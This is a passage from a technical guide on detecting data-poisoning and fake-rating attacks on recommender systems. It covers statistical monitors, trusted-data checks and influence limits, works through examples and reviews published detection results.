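Kappa falls about two and a half times as much as accuracy, but its standard error is also more than twice as large. The attack lowers accuracy by 0.55 standard errors and kappa by 0.63, so the operator gains little by switching to kappa. Kappa does react more strongly to errors on the rarer label. If a nuke attack had spoiled seven correct likes instead, accuracy would have fallen by the same 0.007 but kappa by only 0.013.

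The usual verbal scale for kappa doesn't help either. The guidelines in *Evaluating Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multimodal Search Relevance Judgements* (2024) define values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" agreement. Both 0.555 and 0.537 fall in that band, and the attack would have to spoil 56 correct dislikes to push kappa out of it.

### Keeping the same sample

As with MAE, scoring both models on the same 1,000 ratings removes much of this sampling noise, because only changed predictions then affect the comparison. Random splits are still common in research. Wegmeth and colleagues found that 26 of the 39 full papers at the 2022 RecSys conference used a held-out set that depended on a random seed.

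In the example, seven predictions went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven being for the worse would be 1 in 128. This comparison is McNemar's test. The attack was invisible in a new sample, but this result makes it worth investigating. If all seven ratings belong to one film, the operator can start with that film.

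In real retraining, many predictions change without any attack. Suppose 30 other predictions improve and 30 others get worse. The operator then sees 37 changes for the worse and 30 for the better, and an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time. A fixed sample therefore works best for models whose predictions change little between retrainings. The sample also becomes outdated, because it contains no ratings of items that arrived after the operator chose it.

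### When the balance of labels changes

Kappa depends on how common each label is, so it can change even if the model does not. The model in the example correctly classifies 86 per cent of likes and 69 per cent of dislikes. The table shows how kappa changes if those two rates stay the same while the share of likes in the sample rises.

| Share of likes | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.800 | 0.555 |
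| 75% | 0.818 | 0.529 |
| 90% | 0.844 | 0.387 |

A rise in the share of likes from 65 to 75 per cent lowers kappa by more than the attack did, even though accuracy improves. A holiday season that brings in many satisfied customers could cause such a rise. An operator who draws new samples should therefore keep the share of likes constant or track the recognition rates for likes and dislikes separately. Separate rates also help identify the type of attack, because a push attack mainly lowers the rate for dislikes and a nuke attack mainly lowers the rate for likes.

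### Comparing one model version with the next

A push attack can also correct some wrong predictions. Suppose the model had predicted twelve dislikes for the attacked film, seven of them correctly. If the attack turns all twelve into likes, seven predictions become wrong and five become right. Accuracy falls by only 0.002 and kappa by 0.008, but a direct comparison of the old and new predictions shows twelve changes, all from dislike to like.

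This comparison needs no true labels, so the operator can run both versions on any user and item, including items that nobody has rated. *AEGIS*, a framework for supervising medical AI after it enters use, proposes a comparison of this kind. Older, validated versions of a model would keep running alongside the current one, and a sudden rise in disagreement, especially within one group of patients, would trigger an alarm or block the update. This would extend a system that so far handles only natural drift.

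Measurements on classifiers suggest why the comparison could be useful. *Majority Voting Versus Learned-Threshold Score Aggregation for Verifying IoT Security Events* covers classifiers trained on data from seven sources, including a fridge, a weather sensor and a garage door. To poison a classifier, the researchers flipped 80 per cent of the positive labels in its training data. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect prediction. After poisoning, the coefficient fell only from 0.52 to 0.50 for the most accurate classifier and rose from 0.44 to 0.47 for the weather classifier.

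The garage-door classifier raised alerts on 3 per cent of events before the poisoning and 94 per cent after it. Its kappa only fell from −0.04 to −0.05, because the classifier was no better than chance to begin with. The two versions could have agreed on at most 9 per cent of events, so comparing their outputs would have revealed the change immediately. This comparison would have been less decisive for the fridge classifier, which raised alerts on 60 per cent of events both before and after the poisoning.

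In a recommender, the natural labels are "in this user's top-N list" and "not in it", and the operator should calculate kappa separately for each item. Suppose an attack increased the number of lists containing one film from about 190 to about 3,900 out of 7,463, like the average target in Lam and Riedl's push attack, and otherwise only displaced one film from each affected list. Kappa between the old and new lists would be about 0.05 for the target film, but 0.987 for all 3,404 films together. Ordinary retraining could easily change the lists more than this attack did.

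Kappa fails for an item that was in nobody's list before. Observed and expected agreement are equal for such an item, so kappa is 0 whether it enters five lists or five thousand. Counting the lists it enters is more useful.

Other comparisons do not use labels. Shams and Leith (2023) detect false ratings in matrix factorisation from shifts in the vectors that represent items, and report that this works in several attack scenarios, including some in which the attacker disguises the fake profiles. Rank-biased overlap compares ranked lists, giving the most weight to agreement near the top. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* uses it to compare rankings of search systems, and an operator could apply it to successive recommendation lists.

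Disagreement between versions, like a fall in accuracy, may reflect a real change in users' tastes. If an attack began before the older version was trained, the two versions may agree because both have learned from the fake ratings.

### Agreement between detectors

Kappa can also show whether two detectors flag the same accounts. Percentage agreement is misleading because both detectors leave almost every account unflagged. *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques* (Bojorque, Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) tests three detectors on MovieLens 1M, which has about a million ratings by 6,040 users. All three use the same description of each user, based on rating patterns, timing and the popularity of the rated films. One isolates unusual users by randomly splitting the data, one draws a boundary around typical users, and one is a neural network that tries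 to reconstruct each user's description and flags users whose descriptions it reconstructs badly.

Bojorque and colleagues measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of users that both detectors rank among the most suspicious, divided by the number ranked there by at least one. The similarity was 0.163 for one pair of detectors and 0.282 for each of the other two pairs. If each detector flags 121 users, or 2 per cent, the first pair would have about 34 flagged users in common and the other pairs about 53. Each pair would agree on 97 or 98 per cent of all users, but kappa would be only 0.27 for the first pair and 0.43 for the others. An operator who removed everyone flagged by any detector would therefore remove far more people than one who required all three to agree.

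The average of the three detectors' scores agreed better with each of them, at 0.41 to 0.47, which Bojorque and colleagues interpret as greater stability. But some increase is expected, because the average includes each detector's own score. The data also contained no known attacks, so the experiment cannot show whether the users the detectors agreed on were fake or merely unusual.

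## Watching the flow of ratings by item, user and time

An operator can look for an attack before retraining the model, since a burst of top marks for one film, or a handful of accounts that each rate hundreds of films in a week, may stand out as soon as the ratings arrive. A monitor on the rating stream compares the number and average of incoming ratings with their usual values. Unlike an alarm on overall accuracy, it can point to a particular item or week, so the operator has fewer accounts to investigate.

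### Control limits on an item's mean rating

Factories use control charts to notice when a machine starts producing faulty parts. Bhaumik, Williams and colleagues (2006), in *Securing collaborative filtering against malicious attacks through anomaly detection*, applied the same idea to items in a recommender. The formulas and main results also appear in a thesis by one of them, Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*. The operator groups items with similar numbers of ratings and similar averages, then flags any item whose mean rating falls outside

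M ± A · S / √(n − 0.5)

Here M is the mean rating of the comparison items, S is the average standard deviation of the ratings within an item, and n is the average number of ratings per item, which should be at least 25. The constant A is usually 3.

Suppose S is 1.0. In MovieLens 100K, the little-rated, low-scoring films have an average of 30.8 ratings each and a mean score of 2.61, so the upper limit for this group is 2.61 + 3/√30.8 = 3.15. If 28 fake accounts, or 3 per cent of users, give a typical film in this group the top mark, its mean rises to 3.74 and the monitor flags it. The most-rated films have an average of 246 ratings each and a mean score of 3.82, so their upper limit is 4.01. The same 28 accounts raise the mean of a typical film in that group only to 3.94, so the monitor does not flag it.

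Williams reports recall, the share of attacked films that the monitor flags, and precision, the share of flagged films that were attacked. At an attack size of 3 per cent, recall for push attacks was 100 per cent in both groups of films with few ratings and in the group with a medium number of ratings and a low average. Recall was low for small push attacks on popular, highly rated films, although such films are also the hardest to push. Nuke attacks of 3 per cent were easy to detect in every group.

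The precision figures are less useful to an operator because half of the test cases were attacks, whereas almost every item on a real service is clean. The researchers attacked every test film and compared the results with the same films before the attack. The limits also allow for random variation in an item's ratings but not for real differences in quality. A popular film that audiences rate at 4.2 would exceed the limit of 4.01 without any attack.

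A second version sets the limits at M ± C·σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the k items' means and C is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Williams found its precision much lower. This is because the formula gives the uncertainty in the group's average, not the range in which individual items fall. With 50 comparison films and normally distributed means, about 78 per cent of clean films would lie outside the limits.

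### Comparing one time interval with another

A film's overall mean changes slowly once it has many ratings, so a recent burst of ratings may be easier to see in the mean of a short interval. Bhaumik's group divided the seven months of MovieLens 100K into 72 intervals of three days, treated the first 20 as free of attacks, and inserted fake ratings at random times over the next 20. Their monitor flagged an interval if the film's mean rating in it was outside μ ± z·σ/√n, where μ, σ and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of the film's earlier ratings, and z is 1.96 for a 5 per cent significance level.

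On highly rated films, this method detected small nuke attacks well but small push attacks poorly. Its precision was much lower than the control chart's. One likely reason is that n counts the earlier ratings, but the uncertainty in an interval's mean depends mostly on how many ratings that interval contains. With 70 earlier ratings and σ = 1, the limits are only 0.23 points from the mean, so the average of four genuine ratings would fall outside them nearly two-thirds of the time. Replacing 1/√n with √(1/n + 1/m), where m is the number of ratings in the new interval, would correct this.

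Another option is to group a fixed number of consecutive ratings, however long they take to arrive. *Attack detection in time series for recommender systems* (2006) calculates the mean and entropy of each group. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the star values. If 20 ratings are spread equally over five values, their entropy is 2.32 bits. If ten of them are fake five-star ratings and the other ten are spread equally, the entropy falls to 1.77 bits and the mean rises from 3 to 4.

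The chi-square test compares the whole distribution of ratings. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series in Recommender Systems*, calculate

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum covers each star value, both in the suspect interval and in the item's other ratings. The expected counts are those that would occur if the two sets had the same distribution. In this example, ten of the interval's twelve top ratings are fake.

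| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ratings | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Suspect interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 20 |

The interval contains 12 top marks against an expected 20 × 27/120 = 4.5, so this cell alone contributes (12 − 4.5)²/4.5 = 12.5 to χ². The total is 19.4, above the threshold of 9.488 for a 5 per cent significance level. With five fake ratings instead of ten, χ² would be 8.5, too low to trigger the alarm. The test is only approximate when expected counts are this small.

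A long time interval dilutes a burst with genuine ratings, while a short one produces more false alarms. Gao and colleagues therefore set the boundaries according to the gaps between successive ratings, so that a burst tends to fall within one interval. On MovieLens 100K, this method detected fewer than 45 per cent of push attacks with five fake accounts but over 70 per cent with ten. Among films with at least 20 ratings, it detected more than 90 per cent of attacks at an attack size of 3 per cent. Detection rates differed little between random, average, bandwagon and segment profiles, because the test uses only the target item's ratings.

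Between about 5.6 and 9 per cent of normal intervals also triggered alarms. Even at the lower rate, a film with ten normal intervals has about a 44 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The method assumes the attacker enters all the fake ratings within a short time.

### Monitoring the whole service, heavy raters and single items

Lathia, Hailes and Capra's *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations* (2010) provides the most complete set of monitors for a stream of ratings. They classified attacks by the number of fake accounts and the number of ratings each account enters per week. They processed five samples of 10,000 Netflix profiles in weekly windows, and measured the impact of an undetected attack as the fraction of a week's ratings that were fake.

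The global monitor tracks the average number of ratings per active user. If U users enter R ratings in a week, it raises an alarm when

R/U ≥ m + α·s

where m is the running mean and s the standard deviation. If there is no alarm, it updates the mean:

new m = β·m + (1 − β)·R/U

During an alarm, the mean m stays fixed so that the attack cannot raise the baseline. A lasting but innocent change in behaviour could then keep the alarm on until someone resets it. Lathia and colleagues switched α between 0.5 and 1.5, lowering it after an alarm to make the threshold harder for attackers to learn. They also varied β, which their text caps at 1, but the printed formula never gives a value below 1. With β = 1 the mean would never change, so an operator should choose a value such as 0.9.

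Suppose m = 10, s = 1.2 and α = 1.5. The threshold is 10 + 1.5 × 1.2 = 11.8 ratings per user. In a normal week, 2,000 genuine users enter 20,000 ratings. Of these users, 500 enter more than the running mean. These high-volume raters average 25 ratings each. The table shows the effect of adding fake accounts.

| Fake accounts | Ratings by each | Impact | Ratings per user | Ratings per high-volume rater | Combined score |
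|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 10.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 33% | 14.3 | 37.5 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 300 | 13% | 11.4 | 30.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 40 | 17% | 11.4 | 27.5 | 7.9 |
| 300 | 10 | 13% | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.4 |

Only the attack in which 100 accounts each submit 100 ratings sets off the global alarm. Likewise, on the Netflix data, the global monitor detected large groups of heavy raters but missed small groups of heavy raters and large groups of light raters.

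The user monitor therefore tracks high-volume raters separately. It multiplies their average number of ratings by their share of all active users to get the combined score in the table. The average alone rises sharply when ten accounts enter 300 ratings each. When 100 accounts enter 40 each, it rises by only 10 per cent, while the combined score rises by 26 per cent. On Netflix, monitoring only the average missed attacks with an impact of up to 0.25. The combined score lowered that limit to 0.12, at which nearly one in eight of the week's ratings could still be fake.

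Accounts that enter only ten ratings each look ordinary to both monitors. But if many such accounts are to have much effect, they need to concentrate on the same items. The item monitor flags an item when all three of these conditions hold:

1. It received more ratings in the week than the average item.
2. The mean of those ratings is far from the average item's mean for that week.
3. That mean also differs from the item's historical mean by at least δ, which the researchers set slightly below 2 stars.

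To test the monitors, Lathia and colleagues had groups of fake accounts rate a randomly chosen film, giving it low marks if its mean was above 3 and high marks otherwise. They repeated the test with 50 films in every possible week and on all five samples. With large groups of fake accounts, recall was near 99 per cent and precision near 70 per cent. They also report no false alarms on the unmodified data, which is hard to reconcile with 70 per cent precision, since an attack on one film leaves the ratings of the others unchanged.

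The third condition makes the item monitor easy to evade. With δ = 1.9, the monitor can never flag a push attack on a film with a historical mean of 3.6, because the mean can rise by at most 1.4 stars. For a film with a mean of 2.8, the week's ratings must average at least 4.7, which would take more than six fake 5-star ratings for every typical genuine one. If the fake accounts gave 4 stars instead, the monitor would not flag the attack however many accounts took part. The test attacks always reversed the film's existing reputation, which made them easier for this rule to detect.

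### Spreading an attack over time

Lathia and colleagues also studied how the speed of an attack affects a user-user recommender. Each week they trained it on all earlier ratings and tested it on the next week's. In week 125 they added 100 fake accounts that each gave random ratings to about 10,000 films. RMSE, averaged over all predictions so far, rose and stayed higher for the remaining weeks.

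They then excluded ratings from accounts that first appeared that week. New users still received recommendations, and their ratings counted if they returned in a later week. This removed the effect of the attack, because the fake accounts never came back. In some weeks before the attack, it also made predictions more accurate than the ordinary system's. However, it also excludes ratings from honest people who never return.

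An attacker can defeat this rule by having each account return. The researchers therefore spread the same number of fake ratings over 10, 20, 50 or 100 weeks. Slower attacks were less visible each week, but they also did less damage each week, disturbing RMSE less because more genuine ratings arrived during the attack.

This result is weaker evidence about push attacks, because the experiment used random ratings and measured overall error, not the position of a target item. An obscure film may receive few genuine ratings to dilute the fake ones. If the operator removes no fake ratings, a completed slow attack leaves the same ones in the matrix as a fast attack. The attacker has lost time, but a model that gives old and new ratings equal weight will eventually make the same predictions.

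Slow attacks can raise the baseline, as they can with the accuracy alarm. In the example above, 100 accounts with 40 ratings each bring the weekly average to 11.4, just below the threshold. If they repeat this for ten weeks with β = 0.9, the running mean rises from 10 to 10.9 and the threshold from 11.8 to 12.7, even if s does not change. Freezing the mean during an alarm doesn't prevent this, because the attack never triggers one. Lathia and colleagues left the study of attackers who gradually change their rate to future work.

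### Starting without a clean history

All these monitors need to learn a baseline of normal behaviour. If the attack with 100 accounts and 40 ratings each is already running when the global monitor starts, the monitor will learn a mean of 11.4 and set the threshold at 13.2. The same accounts could then increase their rate to 70 ratings a week without being detected, although more than a quarter of all ratings would be fake.

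Lathia and colleagues assumed that the early Netflix ratings were honest and used them as their baseline. For a new service, they suggest asking a closed group of trusted users to rate items first. If the service has a social network, the operator could also use each account's position in it to identify likely fakes. A new item on an established service also lacks a baseline, because it has no historical mean.

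### Shifts in an item's learned factors

The monitors so far ignore who entered a rating, apart from how active that account was. A top mark from someone who loves horror films is unsurprising for a horror film but may be suspicious for a romance. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, take this into account by measuring how far new ratings move the item's list of factors, b(i). Their update can be written as

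change in b(i) = (A + Σ a(v)a(v)ᵀ)⁻¹ · Σ a(v)·[r(v,i) − p(v,i)]

Both sums run over the users v who entered the new ratings. The matrix A summarises the factors of the users who had already rated the item, plus a small penalty term. A rating moves the item only if it differs from the prediction for that user, and each rating moves it less as the item accumulates ratings.

Suppose a model has one factor, every user's factor is 1, an item has 100 genuine ratings and a factor of 3, and the penalty is negligible. Ten new ratings of 5 raise the item's factor by 10 × (5 − 3)/(100 + 10) ≈ 0.18. Ten ratings of 4 instead raise it by half as much.

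The detector sorts users into groups with similar tastes and picks one group at random as a reference. It processes new ratings in blocks. If a block would increase the distance between an item and the reference group by more than 0.07, the system leaves the whole block out of training. As written, this rule reacts only to movement away from the reference group. It also discards any genuine ratings in the block.

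The table gives detection rates at an attack size of 5 per cent, with filler items drawn from the most popular 20 per cent. Each cell gives the rate for average profiles, then for random ones. The comparison method uses only the average prediction error for an item.

| Data | Vector shift, target rated 5 | Vector shift, target rated 4 | Prediction error, target rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 100%, 97% | 86%, 65% | 51%, 19% |
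| MovieLens 1M | 100%, 100% | 86%, 60% | 55%, 29% |
| Netflix, dense subset | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 40%, 3% |

On the two MovieLens sets, the false-alarm rate was below 10 per cent when the fake accounts gave the top rating. When they gave 4 stars, detecting nearly all the attacks raised the rate to about 35 per cent.

The method failed at attack sizes below 1 per cent. Shams and Leith argue that such small attacks hardly change the target's recommendations, but this may not hold for user-user filtering, where Lam and Riedl achieved an effective push attack with 25 random profiles, or 0.3 per cent of users. The experiments also covered only items with at least 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users. In MovieLens 100K, 44 per cent of films have fewer than 20 ratings in total, so the method would not cover many of the films that are easiest to push. For new items, Shams and Leith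 suggest getting the first ratings from critics or randomly chosen users.

### Accumulating evidence over many ratings

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a small change that persists, which makes it better suited to slow attacks than a separate threshold for each week. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, used one to monitor the ratings that Bitcoin traders received from each other. These networks are not recommenders, but the calculation would work for an item's ratings too. It starts at zero and updates a score S after every rating:

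S = max(0, previous S + c)

Butt assumed that 90 per cent of ratings are positive normally and 70 per cent after a change for the worse. A negative rating then adds ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 to the score, and a positive one subtracts 0.25. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 3.0, so three negative ratings in a row are enough to trigger it. On a recommender, this would detect a nuke attack, and swapping the positive and negative labels would make it detect push attacks instead.

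Adding up excesses in the same way would help detect the slow attack in the earlier example. Suppose the operator keeps the baseline fixed at 10 ratings per user, adds up each week's excess over 10.6 and sets the alarm at 4.8. An average of 11.4 adds about 0.83 a week and triggers the alarm in the sixth week. An attacker who stays below 10.6 would still go undetected, and with a fixed baseline, natural growth in activity would also add to the total.

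Sparse data severely limit this method. Half the traders on Bitcoin-OTC, one of Butt's two networks, had received no more than two ratings, and two ratings can raise the score only to 2.2. Depending on the attack, between 19 and 59 per cent of fraudulent traders received enough ratings to trigger an alarm. False alarms would be a problem on a large service. If 10 per cent of an item's genuine ratings are negative, three in a row will occur about once every 1,100 ratings. At 100,000 ratings a day, that would cause about 90 false alarms daily.

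A monitor on the mean rating also misses attacks that change the distribution but not the mean. For example, changing a 2 and a 4 to a 1 and a 5 leaves the average the same. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, compare the full distribution of an item's recent ratings with that of its past ratings. Their main measure is the average number of stars ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They subtract the difference expected by chance, so that a clean item with a stable distribution does not accumulate suspicion.

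They tested this on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products with at least 300 reviews. The first 120 reviews of each product served as its history. In a later block of 30 reviews, they changed six ratings to 5 stars. This increased the measured difference by 0.076 on average, but the difference grew in only 64 per cent of attacked blocks. In later blocks without manipulation, natural changes produced an average difference of 0.104, even after the correction for chance. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a substantial attack from ordinary drift with an alarm on a single block.

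Guo and colleagues then add up this evidence across all the blocks in which each account appears. Their main comparison paired each fake account, which took part in eight attacked blocks, with an account that had the same history but no manipulation. The fake account had the higher score about 74 per cent of the time. For attacks that preserved the mean, this rose to 91 per cent, while a score based on means did no better than chance.

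Finding those accounts in a real population was harder. The researchers mixed the fake accounts with about 1.68 million historical ones, and an investigator using the method would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts on average to find half of the fakes. Sorting accounts by number of reviews required only 907 inspections, because few real accounts had as many as eight reviews. An attacker who uses each account once escapes the method. In a simulation where fake and genuine accounts were equally active, the method also did no better than chance when the campaign never paused, because genuine users then took part in as many distorted intervals as the fake accounts.

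## Checking new ratings against trusted data

An accuracy alarm compares a new model's predictions with ratings the operator believes are genuine. If some of those ratings are fake, the comparison can favour the attacker. The operator can avoid this by keeping a trusted set of ratings from sources an attacker is unlikely to have used. The operator can also use this set to help decide which new ratings the model should learn from.

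### When the held-out set contains the attack

During an attack, a randomly chosen held-out set contains about the same proportion of fake ratings as the training data.

Suppose a film has 20 genuine ratings (five 1s, ten 2s and five 3s) and 30 fake ratings of 5. The operator holds out a random fifth of them and gets a typical mix of four genuine ratings (1, 2, 2 and 3) and six fake 5s. For simplicity, each model predicts the film's average training rating for everyone. A clean model, trained on the other 16 genuine ratings, predicts 2.0. A poisoned model, trained on those 16 and the other 24 fake ratings, predicts (16 × 2 + 24 × 5)/40 = 3.8. The table gives each model's MAE.

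| Held-out ratings | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 genuine and 6 fake | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 4 genuine only | 0.50 | 1.80 |

On the contaminated set, the poisoned model appears more accurate, so an operator who compared the two models would deploy the wrong one. In this example, the poisoned model has the lower MAE once the film has more than ten fake ratings. It has the lower RMSE from the first fake rating if the held-out set has the same mix as the training data, because the average minimises squared error.

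Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed the same effect with a simple classifier in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They mixed 200 legitimate data points with 30 false ones and used a random half of the data for evaluation. Removing the false points from the training half moved the classifier's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, much closer to the true value of 0. But its accuracy on the evaluation half fell from 82 to 78 per cent, because the false points there now counted as errors. When they removed the false points from both halves, accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

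### Where trusted ratings come from

An operator can get trusted ratings from several sources, but each leaves out part of the catalogue and none is completely safe.

| Source | What it misses | How fake ratings can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing accounts | Items that mainly attract new customers | Attackers buy, bribe or steal old accounts |
| Verified purchases | Items with few sales, and people who bought elsewhere | Sellers buy their own products |
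| Paid raters | Most of a large catalogue | Raters guess instead of trying the item |
| Data from before the attack | Everything released since | The attack began earlier than the operator thinks |

Old accounts are vulnerable because their owners may sell their votes. Resnick and Sami point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) that the news site Digg gave rise to a side market where people could pay for high ratings on their articles.

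Identity checks could make more accounts trustworthy, but *DSybil*, a 2009 study of fake voters by Yu, Shi and colleagues, describes several drawbacks. Asking for a passport or credit card raises privacy concerns and scares users away. Text-message checks do not stop attackers who have cheap phone accounts. Attackers can also get past picture puzzles meant to block automated programs by copying them onto another site, where visitors solve them.

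The main problem for a recommender is that many films may have no trusted ratings. If trusted users enter 5 per cent of all ratings, independently of which film they rate, a film with 100 ratings almost certainly has at least one trusted rating. A film with 20 ratings has a 36 per cent chance of having none, and a film with seven has a 70 per cent chance. Paid raters could fill the gaps, but collecting five ratings for each of the 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K would take 8,410 viewings, or more than eight years of full-time work at two hours per viewing.

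New items are the hardest to check against trusted data. Data from before the attack contain no ratings of them, and long-standing customers may take weeks to try them. An operator can add trusted ratings of new items, but until then a trusted set cannot reveal an attack on them.

A trusted set may also not reflect the tastes of all users. People who buy a product usually expect to like it, so verified buyers may rate it higher on average than other users would. A new batch of genuine ratings from a different kind of customer can worsen predictions for the trusted users.

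### Rejecting ratings that worsen predictions

The most direct use of a trusted set is to test whether new ratings help or harm the model. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this for spam filters and called it reject on negative impact. For a recommender, the procedure would be:

1. Train a model on the ratings accepted so far and measure its error on the trusted set, which stays out of training.
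2. Add the new batch, retrain and measure the error on the same trusted ratings.
3. Reject the batch if the error rises by more than a chosen margin. The operator can set the margin by measuring how much batches of known genuine ratings change the error.

In the example above, adding all 24 fake training ratings raises the error on the four trusted ratings from 0.50 to 1.80, so the operator rejects them. With only one trusted rating, the result depends on which rating the operator happens to have. If it is a 3, the error falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and the operator accepts the fake ratings.

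Nelson and colleagues tested the method on SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are common in spam. One attack sent e-mails containing an entire dictionary. Once the filter had learned to treat all those words as signs of spam, it blocked legitimate mail too. To judge an e-mail, the researchers drew a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, trained the filter with and without that e-mail, and measured the change in errors. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

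The test identified every dictionary e-mail and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary e-mail caused the filter to recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4. The difference was detectable partly because the training sets were so small that one suspect message made up almost 5 per cent of the data. A recommender trained on so few users would make poor predictions, but one account in a large training set has little effect. In the film example, a single fake rating raises the error on the trusted data only from 0.50 to 0.59.

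The method failed against a targeted attack, in which the false e-mails contained words from one particular message the victim was due to receive, such as a competitor's bid. The validation set had no similar messages, so the harm went undetected. A push attack on one film poses the same difficulty if the trusted set contains no ratings of that film.

A push attack can succeed while barely changing overall accuracy. An operator using reject on negative impact would therefore have to compare errors item by item, which again requires trusted ratings of each item.

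The procedure also requires a lot of computation. Testing 1,000 new accounts separately, with five samples each, takes 5,000 extra training runs. Influence functions can avoid some of this work by estimating how removing one training example would change the error on test data. However, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, warns that these estimates are unreliable for modern deep networks. Testing all 1,000 accounts as one batch takes fewer training runs, but if 30 are fake, rejecting the batch discards 970 genuine users.

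### Grouping ratings by source

Baracaldo and colleagues grouped data by source, which reduced the number of tests from one per data point to about one per source. An attacker often controls only some sources, so the false data tend to fall into a few groups. For each source, their method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that source's contribution. If the second model is more accurate on the trusted set, the method removes that source's data.

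They tested this on classifiers with simulated sensors, some of which sent only false readings. The next table gives the classifiers' accuracy, in per cent, under an attack that relabelled readings and altered their values. The comparison method was a version of reject on negative impact that tests each reading separately.

| Readings per device | Devices attacked | No defence | Separate readings | Grouped by device | Genuine data only |
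|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1 | 50.6 | 75.4 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 20% | 67.6 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 93.0 |

Grouping worked better whenever the attacker controlled 20 per cent of the devices. When the attacker controlled 10 per cent and there were 50 readings per device, grouping was worse than no defence. A mistaken rejection does a lot of harm in this method because it deletes everything an honest device has sent.

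The size of the trusted set mattered too. In a related experiment with 1,000 training points, grouping needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to a perfect filter. That experiment involved only one boundary between two classes. A recommender has to predict ratings for thousands of items, and few services could collect that many trusted ratings for each.

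According to Baracaldo and colleagues, the defence for medical classifiers by Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues uses a threshold on kappa, and it too requires trusted data.

Baracaldo and colleagues propose a second version for operators without a trusted set. It divides each source's data between a training set and an evaluation set. When it tests a source, it also removes that source's data from the evaluation set, so the source cannot affect its own assessment. In the film example, if all 30 fake ratings came from one source, the operator would compare the models on the four genuine held-out ratings and correctly reject the source.

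This stops working if the attacker uses several sources that the operator cannot link. Suppose the 30 fake ratings come from six sources, each with four ratings in the training set and one in the evaluation set. When the operator tests one source, the evaluation set still contains five fake ratings from the others. Removing the tested source raises the error from 1.47 to 1.48, so the operator keeps all six. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed independent sources and left collusion to future work. Apart from the small simulation described earlier, their experiments covered only the version with trusted data.

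Grouping ratings by account would help little in a recommender, since each fake account normally rates the target only once. The operator would have to group accounts by something they share, such as a network address, a payment card or a sign-up date. An attacker can vary all of these, though doing so takes some effort or money.

*A Sampling-Based Method for Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Recommendation Systems* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar idea on film, book and anime ratings. The method assumes that fake accounts arrive together and so occupy neighbouring rows of the rating matrix. It divides the rows into blocks, leaves out one block at a time, trains a matrix factorisation model on the rest and predicts ratings for a fixed group of users. A block is suspicious if leaving it out changes those predictions far more than leaving out any other block.

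In a test on MovieLens 1M with 1,000 users and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, one block clearly stood out with ten blocks or fewer. With more blocks, the fake accounts fell into several of them and the differences between blocks became smaller. Choosing users at random for each sample did not work, because every sample contained about 10 per cent fake accounts.

This method needs no trusted set, but Li and colleagues tested only random attack profiles and did not report detection or false-alarm rates. An attacker who opens accounts gradually would avoid the clustering the method depends on. A marketing campaign that brings in many people with similar tastes could also make a genuine block look suspicious.

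### Making raters earn their influence

A recommender can also use each customer's own later ratings as trusted data. If the customer dislikes a film that someone else's rating helped to recommend, that rating was unhelpful, whether or not the account behind it was fake. In 2007 Resnick and Sami used this idea in the influence limiter, which gives new accounts almost no influence until their ratings have improved predictions.

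The limiter keeps a separate credit R for each pair of rater and customer. It starts at c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and c is the total damage it can tolerate. Let p be the prediction for an item before the new rating, and q the prediction if the rating had full influence. One way to write the rule is:

influence = min(1, R)

new prediction = p + influence × (q − p)

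new R = R + error of p − error of the new prediction

The last step happens when the customer rates the item. Errors must range from 0 to 1, as squared error does when a like counts as 1 and a dislike as 0. A rating cannot do more damage than the credit behind it, so each account's net damage is at most c/n and the total for n accounts is at most c. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many users are honest.

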